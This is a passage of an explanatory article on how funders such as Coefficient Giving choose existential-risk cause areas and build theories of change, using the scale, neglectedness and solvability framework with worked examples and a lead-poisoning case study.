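# How cause areas are selected and theories of change built for existential-risk work

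## What does choosing a cause and building a theory of change involve?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, as would one that left scattered survivors who could never rebuild. Since the early 2000s, a loose network of philosophers, donors and charities has tried to make such catastrophes less likely. Their money and time are limited, so they need a way to choose which problems to work on (cause selection) and an account of how a grant or a career would lower the risk (a theory of change).

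### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning that they annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly. Other global risks are "endurable", though they can still be terrible. Bostrom put a decade-long Nazi-style empire in that class because humanity could eventually recover.

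Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It includes any risk of severe harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population and then ended would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Definitions of existential risk differ. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a 2022 US law that limits "existential risk" to human extinction, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used the same narrow sense in the assessment that RAND, a research organisation, wrote for the US government. Under that definition, a permanent collapse with survivors is only a global catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes another case, permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but lose meaningful influence for good, possibly without any acute disaster at the start. Philosophers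 haven't settled on a definition either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define the catastrophe by how things actually turn out or by how the prospects look at the time. If a plague left humanity with even odds of recovering, the catastrophe might already have happened under the definition based on prospects, but nobody could yet say whether it had under the one based on outcomes. The choice of definition has some practical effect, since a project to help survivors rebuild looks much better if permanent collapse counts as an existential catastrophe than if only extinction does.

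People disagree less about the planning terms. A cause area is a broad problem that people can devote money or careers to, such as engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of pathogens that someone has designed or modified. An intervention is a specific activity meant to make progress on a problem, such as stockpiling reusable respirators for power and water plant crews.

A theory of change is an explicit causal chain from an activity to its final outcome, with the assumption behind each link. The chain for the respirators might start with a donor paying for a stockpile. When a pathogen spreads, the crews get their masks within days, assuming that someone has detected the outbreak and knows where the crews are. Masked crews keep working, assuming that the masks stop this pathogen and that the crews trust them. Power and water stay on, and enough of society holds together to develop a vaccine.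 If one link fails, the masks may have no effect.

Suppose the stockpile costs $10 million and has a 1-in-50 chance of saving a million lives, but otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: 0.02 × 1,000,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20,000 lives. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If there is a 75% chance that a government would have bought the same masks anyway, the donor's expected counterfactual impact is 5,000 lives, ignoring whatever the government does with the money it saves. That is an average of 500 lives per million dollars.

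Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next dollar. Once the plant crews have masks, an eleventh million dollars might equip office staff and save 50 expected lives, and 50 is the figure that matters to anyone deciding whether to give more. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how this large philanthropic funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has tried to apply the idea across its budget. If an extra dollar would do more good in one of its funds than in another, money should move to that fund until an extra dollar would do about as much good in either.

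### Four separate decisions

A donor who has chosen engineered pandemics as a cause still has to pick an intervention, find someone to carry it out and decide when to pay. People discussing "what to work on" often treat these decisions as one, although the evidence for each is different.

Choosing a cause means choosing a problem to work on, such as engineered pandemics rather than pandemics in general. *Why We're Launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, which presents a training programme for the field, gives the standard reason for focusing on engineered pandemics. Natural diseases evolve to spread and reproduce, and killing the host is at most a side effect, whereas a human designer could aim to kill. Bostrom was already worried in 2002 about a "doomsday virus" that combined long latency with high mortality. He pointed to an accident in Australia, where researchers trying to make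 a contraceptive virus for mice produced a modified mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident is decent evidence that a modest change can make a virus far deadlier and partly defeat a vaccine, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to do the same to a human virus. More recent worries include mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and viruses engineered with AI tools. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity*, a call for projects that closed in May 2026, names both.

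People who agree on how bad an engineered pandemic would be can still favour different interventions. When Coefficient Giving announced the call, it asked both for work that stops engineered threats from emerging and for work that improves the response if prevention fails. Its biosecurity lead, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, has a four-part plan that focuses entirely on response: protective equipment such as respirators, hardening buildings and infrastructure against germs, detection systems that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, and rapid medical countermeasures. Someone who thinks that a few laboratories and suppliers control the dangerous inputs might reasonably prefer to guard those, while someone who expects AI to spread the know-how widely will put less faith in guarding anything and more in defences that work against any attacker.

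Then there is the organisation or person. A respirator stockpile needs somebody to design it, negotiate with plant operators and keep it in working order for years. Coefficient takes this seriously enough that, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, it will hold off on entering some areas if it can't find the right leader. In the spring of 2026 Coefficient Giving called people, and not funding, the biggest bottleneck in its work on global catastrophic risks. That changes the counterfactual arithmetic for a career. The usual discount on taking a job is that somebody nearly as good would have taken it instead. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* reports that when a strong candidate declines an offer from Coefficient, the result is often one grantmaker fewer, and money that sits in an account for another year. (An employer with vacancies has a reason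 to stress this, though the mechanism is plausible.)

Timing is the decision people most easily forget. Coefficient Giving warned in a notice published in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that the window for reducing engineered biological risks may be short. Its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives a more general reason for speed: organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

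COVID-19 shows that a funder can choose a real problem and fund work on it early, yet still not see the changes needed. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organisation had supported the growth of the biosecurity field before the pandemic. He credits the work with some meaningful accomplishments, but calls the global response "deeply suboptimal" and says that the necessary reforms have largely not followed. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a different intervention or different grantees would have done better, or whether philanthropy on that scale could ever have moved governments.

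### What makes existential risk unusual

Existential-risk work can use almost none of the methods for evaluating a charity that hands out bed nets. The charity can count nets, and researchers can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without them.

Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Probabilities in this field are judgments based on what people know at the time. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which raised some concern beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding had to act on what they knew.

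The lack of precedent also reduces the attention such risks get. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) gives three reasons why rare catastrophes are neglected. People judge likelihood by how easily they recall examples, and these catastrophes have none; their concern doesn't grow with the number of victims; and penalties after the fact deter poorly when the disaster might leave no one to impose them.

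An existential catastrophe can also happen at most once. Societies learned to handle fires, car crashes and influenza by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting, but Bostrom calls this reactive approach unworkable where the first failure is final. Wiener argues that the best reason to act in advance is this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. Lesser disasters can still test parts of a theory of change. An ordinary pandemic will show whether plant crews actually wear their masks, but not whether the plan would prevent an existential catastrophe.

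Success is very hard to observe. Suppose the chance of an existential pandemic is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a programme halves it. Without the programme, the chance of avoiding such a pandemic for fifty years is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95%. With the programme, it is about 97.5%. Fifty years without one are therefore likely either way, and give funders very little evidence that the programme worked and critics very little evidence that it was a waste. The programme may still have been an excellent use of money.

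Finally, most of the claimed benefit falls on people who do not yet exist. An extinction-level pandemic would kill everyone alive, but the larger figures in this literature come from also counting the generations who would otherwise have followed. Bostrom noted that the size of this addition depends on whether and how much one discounts future benefits, so a reader who gives little weight to possible future people will get much smaller numbers from the same facts. Future people also can't vote, pay or complain. Safety from extinction is a global public good too. Everyone benefits regardless of who pays, so markets and individual governments tend to supply too little of it. That gives philanthropists a reason to step in, but it doesn't show them whether their work is effective.

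### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

The main institution in this field grew out of a search for charities whose work was measurable, repeatable and proven, the opposite of existential-risk work. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends in the finance industry were trying to decide where to donate and found that useful information was rarely public. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 and started GiveWell as a full-time project.

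GiveWell invited charities to show that their work was proven and cost-effective. In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) describes what went wrong with this plan. Most of the convincing evidence was about interventions, such as insecticide-treated nets, and few charities could add much to it from their own data. The strongest interventions were mostly in global health and nutrition. By 2012, after more than three years of intensive searching, GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon. Karnofsky had also expected nonprofits to arrive with their own agendas, as companies do, but they kept asking what GiveWell wanted to fund.

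GiveWell had by then begun to widen its search. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) set aside about a quarter of research time for giving opportunities of any form in any sector, for which donors had already committed at least $1 million. The same year, GiveWell met Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who were launching their foundation, Good Ventures.

In a 2012 essay on "strategic cause selection", GiveWell set out the idea that has shaped the field since. It said that major foundations pick their broad areas "from the heart" and only then apply careful thought to strategy and grantees. GiveWell guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from that first, least examined step, though it acknowledged that this was a working hypothesis. Berger's later *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article presented the hypothesis as its first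 lesson, with examples such as Strep A, which causes nearly as many deaths as HIV/AIDS but attracts around 100 times less money for vaccine research. Such comparisons show that funding isn't allocated according to need, but they involve diseases whose deaths can be counted, and extending them to existential risk takes further argument. Coefficient now screens causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability.

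According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell Labs began exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013 and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. The project separated from GiveWell in 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019. On 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to reflect its growing work for donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

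Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, over 50% more than in 2024. Its commitments to AI safety (work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and its commitments to biosecurity rose from $30 million to $65 million. In the spring of 2026, it planned to give around $1 billion that year to AI safety and catastrophic biological risk combined. By September, after committing $352 million in August, it was on track to pass $1 billion on AI safety alone and had put more than $150 million into biosecurity.

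Funding for global health, an older and proven cause, is growing too. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that global health had received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving so far, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell put its 2025 grants at $418 million and expected its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion.

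## How do importance, neglectedness and tractability produce a ranking?

Coefficient Giving screens causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Informally, importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little other donors, businesses and governments are doing about it, and tractability is whether extra money could lead to clear progress. A problem that looks good on all three is probably a better use of the next dollar than one that looks bad on all three, but most real choices aren't that easy. A donor choosing between a huge, crowded problem and a smaller one that nobody funds needs to know how much size makes up for how much crowding, and can't work that out from the informal definitions.

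### Multiplying three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a charity that gives career advice, turns the questions into quantities. Coefficient created the framework, and 80,000 Hours worked out the quantitative version with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford. It uses the word "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability, and each quantity is a ratio:

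- Scale is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiplying them gives:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

"Percent solved" appears once on the bottom and once on the top, so it cancels, and "percent increase in resources" cancels in the same way. That leaves the good done by an extra dollar, which is marginal cost-effectiveness. (Anyone choosing a career can put "extra person" in place of "extra dollar".)

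Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to estimate. Another $1 million is a 1% increase for a problem that already receives $100 million a year, but a 0.1% increase for one that receives $1 billion.

### The assumption of logarithmic returns

The formula holds for any problem because it is only arithmetic. It becomes a useful shortcut if solvability stays roughly constant as a field grows, so that returns are logarithmic and each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem.

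Suppose that solving a whole problem would do 1,000 units of good, and that each doubling of resources solves 5% of it, or 50 units. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million, but costs ten times as much. An extra $1 million adds 50 × log₂(101/100), or about 0.72 units, when spending is $100 million, and 50 × log₂(1,001/1,000), or about 0.07 units, when it is $1 billion.

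| | $100 million already going in | $1 billion already going in |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per 1% of the problem solved | 10 units | 10 units |
| Share of the problem solved per 1% more resources | about 0.072% | about 0.072% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | about 0.72 units | about 0.07 units |

Spreading the 50 units evenly over the first doubling would give 0.5 units per million instead of 0.72. The figures differ because the first million of a doubling achieves more than the last, but the difference hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.

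Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to expect returns to follow this curve. He imagined a field made up of many separate problems, whose costs vary enormously and whose benefits have little to do with their costs. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and that solving any one of them does one unit of good. If people solve the cheapest first, the first ten units cost $10 million, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in total spending therefore buys roughly the same amount of additional good.

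Returns can be roughly logarithmic even when nobody in the field knows which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also modelled this case, assuming that everyone works on all the problems in parallel. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. Exactly logarithmic returns would have halved the value.

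Real data fit the pattern loosely. US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace while research spending has grown exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew the same conclusion in 1978 from the number of first-rate scientific discoveries.

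The logarithmic approximation is worst at the very start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. Wagner-Döbler measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors, and it isn't clear how good that measure is. With square-root returns, ten times as much spending cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of about three, compared with ten under logarithmic returns. Some existential-risk fields are young, so the formula may overstate how much crowding reduces the value of further spending on them.

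The formula is also hard to apply to problems where work brings no benefit until it is finished. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so "percent solved" seems to mean very little until the end. The usual answer is to treat the percentage as an expected value. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. If nobody knows whether a breakthrough needs a few million dollars of work or many billions, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of reaching it. The formula can therefore still guide decisions made in advance, though the actual history of such a field would show a long period without benefits and then one enormous success.

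Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary. If doubling the resources spent on a problem solves 1% of it, solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the current resources. Few problems under serious consideration are less tractable than that, and no doubling can solve more than 100%, so most candidates probably fall within a factor of 100 of each other. The main exceptions are problems like faster-than-light travel, which nobody has any idea how to begin solving. Spending varies far more. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1.

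### From ratios to scores

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that users can add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios.

Eliminating a hypothetical risk that contributes one percentage point to the chance of human extinction would score 14 for scale. If 1,000 people work on the risk full time, it scores 6 for neglectedness, and if doubling their number would solve 1% of the problem, it scores 4 for solvability. The total is 24. We can check this by multiplying. The doubling would reduce the chance of extinction by 1% of one percentage point, or 0.01 percentage points. One extra person is a thousandth of the doubling and so would reduce it by 0.00001 percentage points, or one in ten million. 80,000 Hours gives the same figure for a score of 24.

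Comparing extinction risk with disease requires an exchange rate. In the scoring table, a 0.01% cut in extinction risk scores the same as saving 10 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in full health) a year. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend heavily on values. Someone who cares less about future generations could use the same formula with a different table and might get a very different ranking.

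EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores made risks from AI more than a thousand times as promising to work on as health in the developing world. 80,000 Hours does not believe that gaps this large are real, because an extreme score may just be a mistake and work on a problem that seems unimportant can turn out to be unexpectedly useful. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100, and regards a difference of three or less as a close call. It therefore doesn't rely on the scores to rank two problems that differ by a factor of ten.

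People choosing a career also add a score of up to four points for personal fit, so an exceptional fit counts for as much as a hundredfold difference between causes.

The ranking also depends heavily on how broadly each problem is defined. Malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health. Someone who wants a cause to rank higher can exploit this by defining it more narrowly. If "engineered pandemics" looks crowded, "respirators for water workers in one particular city" may have no funding at all, so the first dollar would be an infinite percentage increase in resources. 80,000 Hours avoids infinite values by assuming that at least $1 million goes towards any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This assumption doesn't settle how broadly to define a problem, so comparisons are fair only between problems of similar breadth.

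### Does neglectedness count twice?

The middle terms cancel when the three ratios are multiplied, so anyone who can fill in all three already knows the good done per dollar. This leaves open why neglectedness is needed as a separate factor.

The practical defence of the framework is that its parts are easier to guess than the whole. Hardly anyone has an intuition about how much good $1,000 does in AI safety. People can roughly guess how much it would matter to solve the problem, how much progress twice as many researchers would make, and how much money is being spent now, and they can notice when one of those guesses is implausible. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about political advocacy and original research, where there are often no cost-effectiveness figures from past projects to use instead.

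The informal version causes a more serious problem, which is double counting. If "tractable" means that another million dollars would achieve a lot, tractability already depends on how crowded the field is. In the worked example, another million dollars solves about 0.072% of the problem when spending is $100 million and 0.0072% when it is $1 billion. Someone who uses those figures for tractability and then multiplies the less crowded case by ten for neglectedness will conclude that it is a hundred times better, when it is ten times better. Scoring importance can also count neglectedness twice, because a neglected problem often looks big because nobody is solving it.

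80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative score for solvability with the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Doubling costs more in a crowded field, and this definition means that the effect of crowding is counted under neglectedness instead of solvability.

The other option is to define tractability as the share of the problem solved by the next dollar. Importance times tractability then determines the ranking, and neglectedness is just one of the factors that affect tractability, alongside political opposition, commercial incentives and how much coordination a solution requires. In practice, a researcher would start with a rough ranking by importance relative to current spending, since those two are fairly easy to measure, and then ask whether the other factors differ enough to overturn it. This method doesn't produce a neat total, and it still assumes diminishing returns.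 For a decision worth tens of millions of dollars, it is probably the more honest way to proceed, because people have to argue about whether, say, technical AI safety research can make progress, which is hard to do when all they have is a score of 4.

However one defines the terms, low spending on a problem is only a clue that more money would do a lot of good there. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee a higher marginal impact in neglected causes. Two problems can both have diminishing returns while one has a much steeper curve, and other donors may have stayed away from a problem because they looked and found nothing worth funding. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. The main bad reason it suggests is that they don't value what is at stake, and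 it argues that a person who cares about something X times as much as the average person should expect about X times the impact by working on it. Its example is future generations, which is why the argument appeals so strongly to people who work on existential risk. The argument gives them a reason to look at existential risks first, but it doesn't show that anyone has found something useful to do about them.

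Even estimating how much is spent on a problem takes some judgement. Very little money goes directly towards preventing ageing, and most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research on other subjects. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort and lowers the solvability score to compensate. Some of the effort in a field may also cancel out. Campaigners for and against nuclear power both count as resources for climate change, although money spent by one side makes the other side's job harder.

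### Set-up costs, projects and urgency

Diminishing returns can also fail to hold when a cause has received very little work. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes finding animal-welfare issues that almost nobody worked on, such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. saulius first saw this neglect as purely an advantage, but later as partly a drawback, because the first people to take up a cause have to do the set-up work, beginning with learning a subject that nobody has explained.

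Suppose the first $2 million in a new field goes on surveys and training and achieves nothing by itself. A donor with $1 million should stay out unless others will follow, while a donor with $20 million can cover the initial $2 million and fund the work that comes after it. 80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more likely inside organisations than across whole problems, and that early work has the extra benefit of showing whether the problem is worth pursuing. In Coefficient's experience, the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. But Coefficient is a large funder that commits for several years, so it can afford those initial costs, and a small donor shouldn't assume that its own first dollars will go as far.

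The next objection is that donors fund projects rather than problems. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* warns that ranking problems doesn't help much unless people also find the best solutions to them. In the worked example, the next million dollars does only 0.07 units of good in the billion-dollar field if it goes to typical work at the margin. An overlooked project there could easily be twenty times better than the typical one, and would then do more good than the typical project in the less crowded field. Coefficient accepts the point and says that donors with expertise can find leverage in crowded areas.

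Defenders reply that the framework is for deciding where to look. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes the usual method as two steps, first comparing causes and then searching for interventions in the promising ones. Using the framework for the first step seems reasonable, since nobody can investigate every project and a crude filter saves time. The problem is that people also apply the filter in the second step, and turn down a particular climate project because climate change "isn't neglected". Once there is a decent estimate of what the project would do, its field's total budget matters little.

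Urgency is not one of the three factors, which looks odd for a framework used to compare catastrophes. If two risks are equally bad and one will arrive much sooner, it seems the sooner one should get money first. The best reply is that neglectedness should include future spending. Suppose two problems each receive $100 million a year, and one reaches its critical point in five years and the other in fifty. The first will have received $500 million by then and the second $5 billion, so with logarithmic returns to the total, an extra million does ten times as much good on the first. One could also count limited time to act as part of tractability. Either way, the three factors can cover urgency only if the person scoring adds it, and the standard scoring table uses current annual spending. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to handle problems that will attract much more effort later.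 That matters particularly for AI safety, where one funder's annual commitments are on course to grow about sixfold in two years.

### How Coefficient Giving investigates a cause

Coefficient uses the three criteria as headings for its research rather than as scores to add up. The research gets more expensive at each stage. Since 2012, Coefficient has looked into hundreds of potential causes, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms.

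The process begins with a shallow investigation, in which a researcher reads background material and talks to a few experts. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed the questions to answer: what the problem is, how important it is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. In December 2025, Coefficient announced a shallow investigation of hepatitis D that estimated the burden of the disease and examined the barriers to tackling it and the possible openings for a funder.

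Coefficient gives promising causes a medium-depth investigation, which involves a thorough literature review, many more conversations, an outline strategy and sometimes a few exploratory grants to see what there is to fund. The researcher then tentatively judges whether the area has enough opportunities above Coefficient's "bar", the minimum cost-effectiveness it will accept. This partly corrects the framework's weakness in assessing projects, because the researcher is now looking at specific projects to fund. If there are enough opportunities, Coefficient launches a fund, looks for someone to lead it and commits for several years. It reviews each fund periodically and may expand it, spin it off or wind it down.

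Coefficient illustrates the process with lead poisoning, which isn't an existential risk but does show each step. When Open Philanthropy launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund in September 2024, it compared lead's estimated death toll of around 1.5 million a year with 1.2 million for tuberculosis and 750,000 for malaria. Lead is the biggest of the three problems by deaths, but the smallest by disability-adjusted life years, which count years lost to illness as well as to early death. It accounts for 34 million of these a year, against 47 million for tuberculosis and 55 million for malaria.

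Neglectedness made the choice of measure almost irrelevant. Lead had been getting around $15 million a year from philanthropists, less than 1% of the funding for either of the other two. Even using the measure that is worse for lead, the burden per philanthropic dollar comes out at least sixty times higher than for malaria. (The comparison leaves out any work on lead that governments and companies pay for themselves.)

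The remaining criterion was tractability, and Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds* describes how it responded to its doubts there. It investigated how lead causes harm and commissioned new studies where the evidence was weaker, such as on education and earnings. It still didn't know whether anyone could reduce exposure cheaply on a large scale, because so few had tried. Through GiveWell, it made exploratory grants to two charities: Pure Earth, for work on contaminated spices in South Asia, and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, for work on paint in Malawi and elsewhere.

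The results were much better than Coefficient had expected. In Bangladesh, traders had been selling turmeric with high levels of lead. After a 2019 study exposed this, the food safety authority introduced fines, monitoring and education, and a follow-up study suggested that blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. Coefficient estimates that removing lead from turmeric there will prevent five years of exposure that would eventually have caused 20,000 deaths. In Malawi, paint containing lead fell from 67% of the consumer market in 2021 to 24% in 2023, after the charity helped the government improve its testing and auditing. Blood lead levels in Georgia also fell by 60% over four years, during a project that began before Coefficient was involved.

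Funding grew only after that. Coefficient launched a programme on lead exposure in October 2023, and by September 2024 it and its partners had committed $104 million to the Lead Exposure Action Fund, to be spent by the end of 2027. The fund paid out $42 million in its first year, and total philanthropic spending on lead rose from under $15 million a year to over $70 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund*, the fund has now made more than 20 grants, totalling more than $60 million. Bonnifield's *CGD Lead Poisoning Update* reports that Coefficient and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, invited bids in 2026 for up to $5 million in further research on lead.

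By the framework's logic, this kind of success makes the cause less attractive. If returns are logarithmic, going from $15 million to $70 million cuts the value of the next dollar to about a fifth of what it was. Coefficient Giving wants other funders to add still more. *How we're fighting lead exposure* lists outcomes it regards as middling for the end of 2027, including at least ten countries largely free of lead paint and an increase in other funders' commitments from about $5 million a year to at least $50 million. A cause that started sixty times ahead can still be worth funding after losing much of that advantage.

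Caution also led Coefficient to miss several chances to fund work on lead sooner, even though its first investigations had looked very promising. Berger's *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article lists this among the organization's largest regrets. Yet lead was unusually easy to investigate. A blood test can show within a few years whether an exploratory grant worked, whereas a similar grant for preventing an engineered pandemic might show only that a capable team exists and has done what it promised.

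### Changing the weights

Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has changed how it weighs the three criteria, and its two recent accounts of the change differ slightly. On its cause selection page, it says that it now puts "significantly more weight" on importance relative to the other factors and somewhat less on tractability, and that a cause doesn't need to be neglected if it is important enough. Berger's article describes a shift from tractability towards both importance and neglectedness.

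The reasoning on tractability is the same in both. Political and technical openings come and go unpredictably, so a problem that looks hopeless in year two may not look hopeless in year five. Coefficient's favourite example is housing. It began supporting the campaign to loosen American zoning laws in 2015, when politicians had little interest, and the movement went on to win major reforms in California and New York. The example shows that early pessimism can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence for a general rule, since a funder is more likely to tell stories about hopeless-looking causes that succeeded than about ones that stayed hopeless.

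Weighting the factors is a slightly odd idea when the formula multiplies them, because making any one factor ten times larger makes the answer ten times larger. Discounting tractability makes sense if the estimates are mostly noise, since it is then sensible to assume that problems are closer to average in tractability than they look. The case for favouring importance over neglectedness is less obvious. Spending figures may also be unreliable, or returns may fall more slowly than the logarithmic curve implies, as the square-root pattern in young fields would suggest.

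The disagreement would matter if one problem were ten times as important as another, already received ten times as much money, and seemed equally tractable. The formula would rank the two problems equally. So would Berger's version, at least if importance and neglectedness have gained weight equally, but the version on Coefficient's page would favour the larger, better-funded problem.

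## Should the search start from a cause or from a proven intervention?

Coefficient Giving arrived at lead poisoning by comparing problems. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, whose results with paint in Malawi helped to persuade it, came from a search that started with interventions. The project began at Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator now called Ambitious Impact (AIM), where researchers compare hundreds of specific ideas for new charities and recruit founders for the few they select. Both approaches led to lead. In existential-risk work they often lead to different choices, because hardly any proven interventions address the largest problems, so a donor's starting point can determine what they fund.

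### Three orders and their premises

People in this field most commonly choose a cause first and then look for projects within it. *Our approach to charity*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, calls this a "problem-first approach". It makes sense if causes differ so much that a good project in a poor cause rarely beats an ordinary one in a great cause. It also requires that fundable projects exist in the chosen cause.

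A donor can instead start from a narrow intervention with good evidence behind it, such as bed nets, and move on to bigger and less familiar problems. This only works if something about the first success still applies to those problems. That might be the intervention's mechanism, the method used to find it, or the moral reasoning that made it attractive, and these support the move to very different degrees.

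The remaining approach is to start with a large, vague cause like "catastrophic pandemics" and narrow it to something people can build and test in the next few years. This assumes that something so narrow would still work, and still matter, during a catastrophe.

### From rich-country charity to future generations

80,000 Hours widened its search over about 15 years, and its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives the reasons for each step.

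It started in 2009 with the problems that most people in rich countries work on, such as education and homelessness in their own countries. It estimates that the poorest 800 million people are about 20 times poorer than someone on the US poverty line, so resources should go about 20 times as far in global health. Choosing the best health interventions multiplies that by roughly five, so the total is about 100 times.

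Only the factor of five comes from trials. Researchers had ranked health treatments by the healthy years gained per dollar, and the best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times the median. The original analysis contained mistakes that inflated the top result, but the top interventions stayed at the top after correction. The factor of 20 is inferred from incomes, but the cost of saving a life provides a decent cross-check. British and American public agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while 80,000 Hours puts the cost through GiveWell's recommended charities at $3,000, and Berger's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review puts it at around $5,000. Those figures imply a 200- to 330-fold gap, so the claim of a hundredfold difference looks fairly safe.

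The next step was factory farming, which has no such trials behind it, and 80,000 Hours relies mainly on the record of campaigns. One campaign cost about $85 million over ten years and persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. 80,000 Hours credits it with sparing around a billion birds, at less than nine cents each. Nobody randomised the companies, so how many would have switched anyway is a matter of judgement. The step also needs a new moral premise about how to weigh a hen's suffering against a child's life.

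80,000 Hours then turns to future generations. It asks the reader to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest, where a child steps on it 100 years later. If the delay doesn't make the injury matter less, future people count. With one generation per century and 100 million habitable years, there could be a million future generations. This argument addresses how much is at stake, but provides no evidence about any intervention. 80,000 Hours next asks which risks could end civilisation, and ranks engineered pandemics above climate change and advanced AI above both. Its evidence at this stage is the falling cost of biotechnology, past pandemics, expert surveys, forecasts and economic models.

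So the trial evidence is of limited use beyond global health. The moral argument applies most widely, since someone who thinks that distance in space doesn't matter has some reason to think the same about species and time. The habit of looking for large groups who can't vote or pay for help is also useful for other causes. The health data show that options can differ enormously in how much good they do and that ordinary giving doesn't track the differences, which is a good reason to keep searching after finding bed nets.

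The health data isn't evidence that any particular pandemic or AI project works. Suppose a health charity reliably does one unit of good per dollar, and an existential-risk project would do 10,000 units per dollar if it succeeded. The second is the better bet if its chance of success is above 1 in 10,000. Even flawless malaria trials can't show whether that chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. 80,000 Hours argues for each step separately and never claims that malaria trials support work on AI. But a reader who came to trust its argument because of the health data needs other grounds for most of that trust by the end.

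### Screening interventions instead of causes

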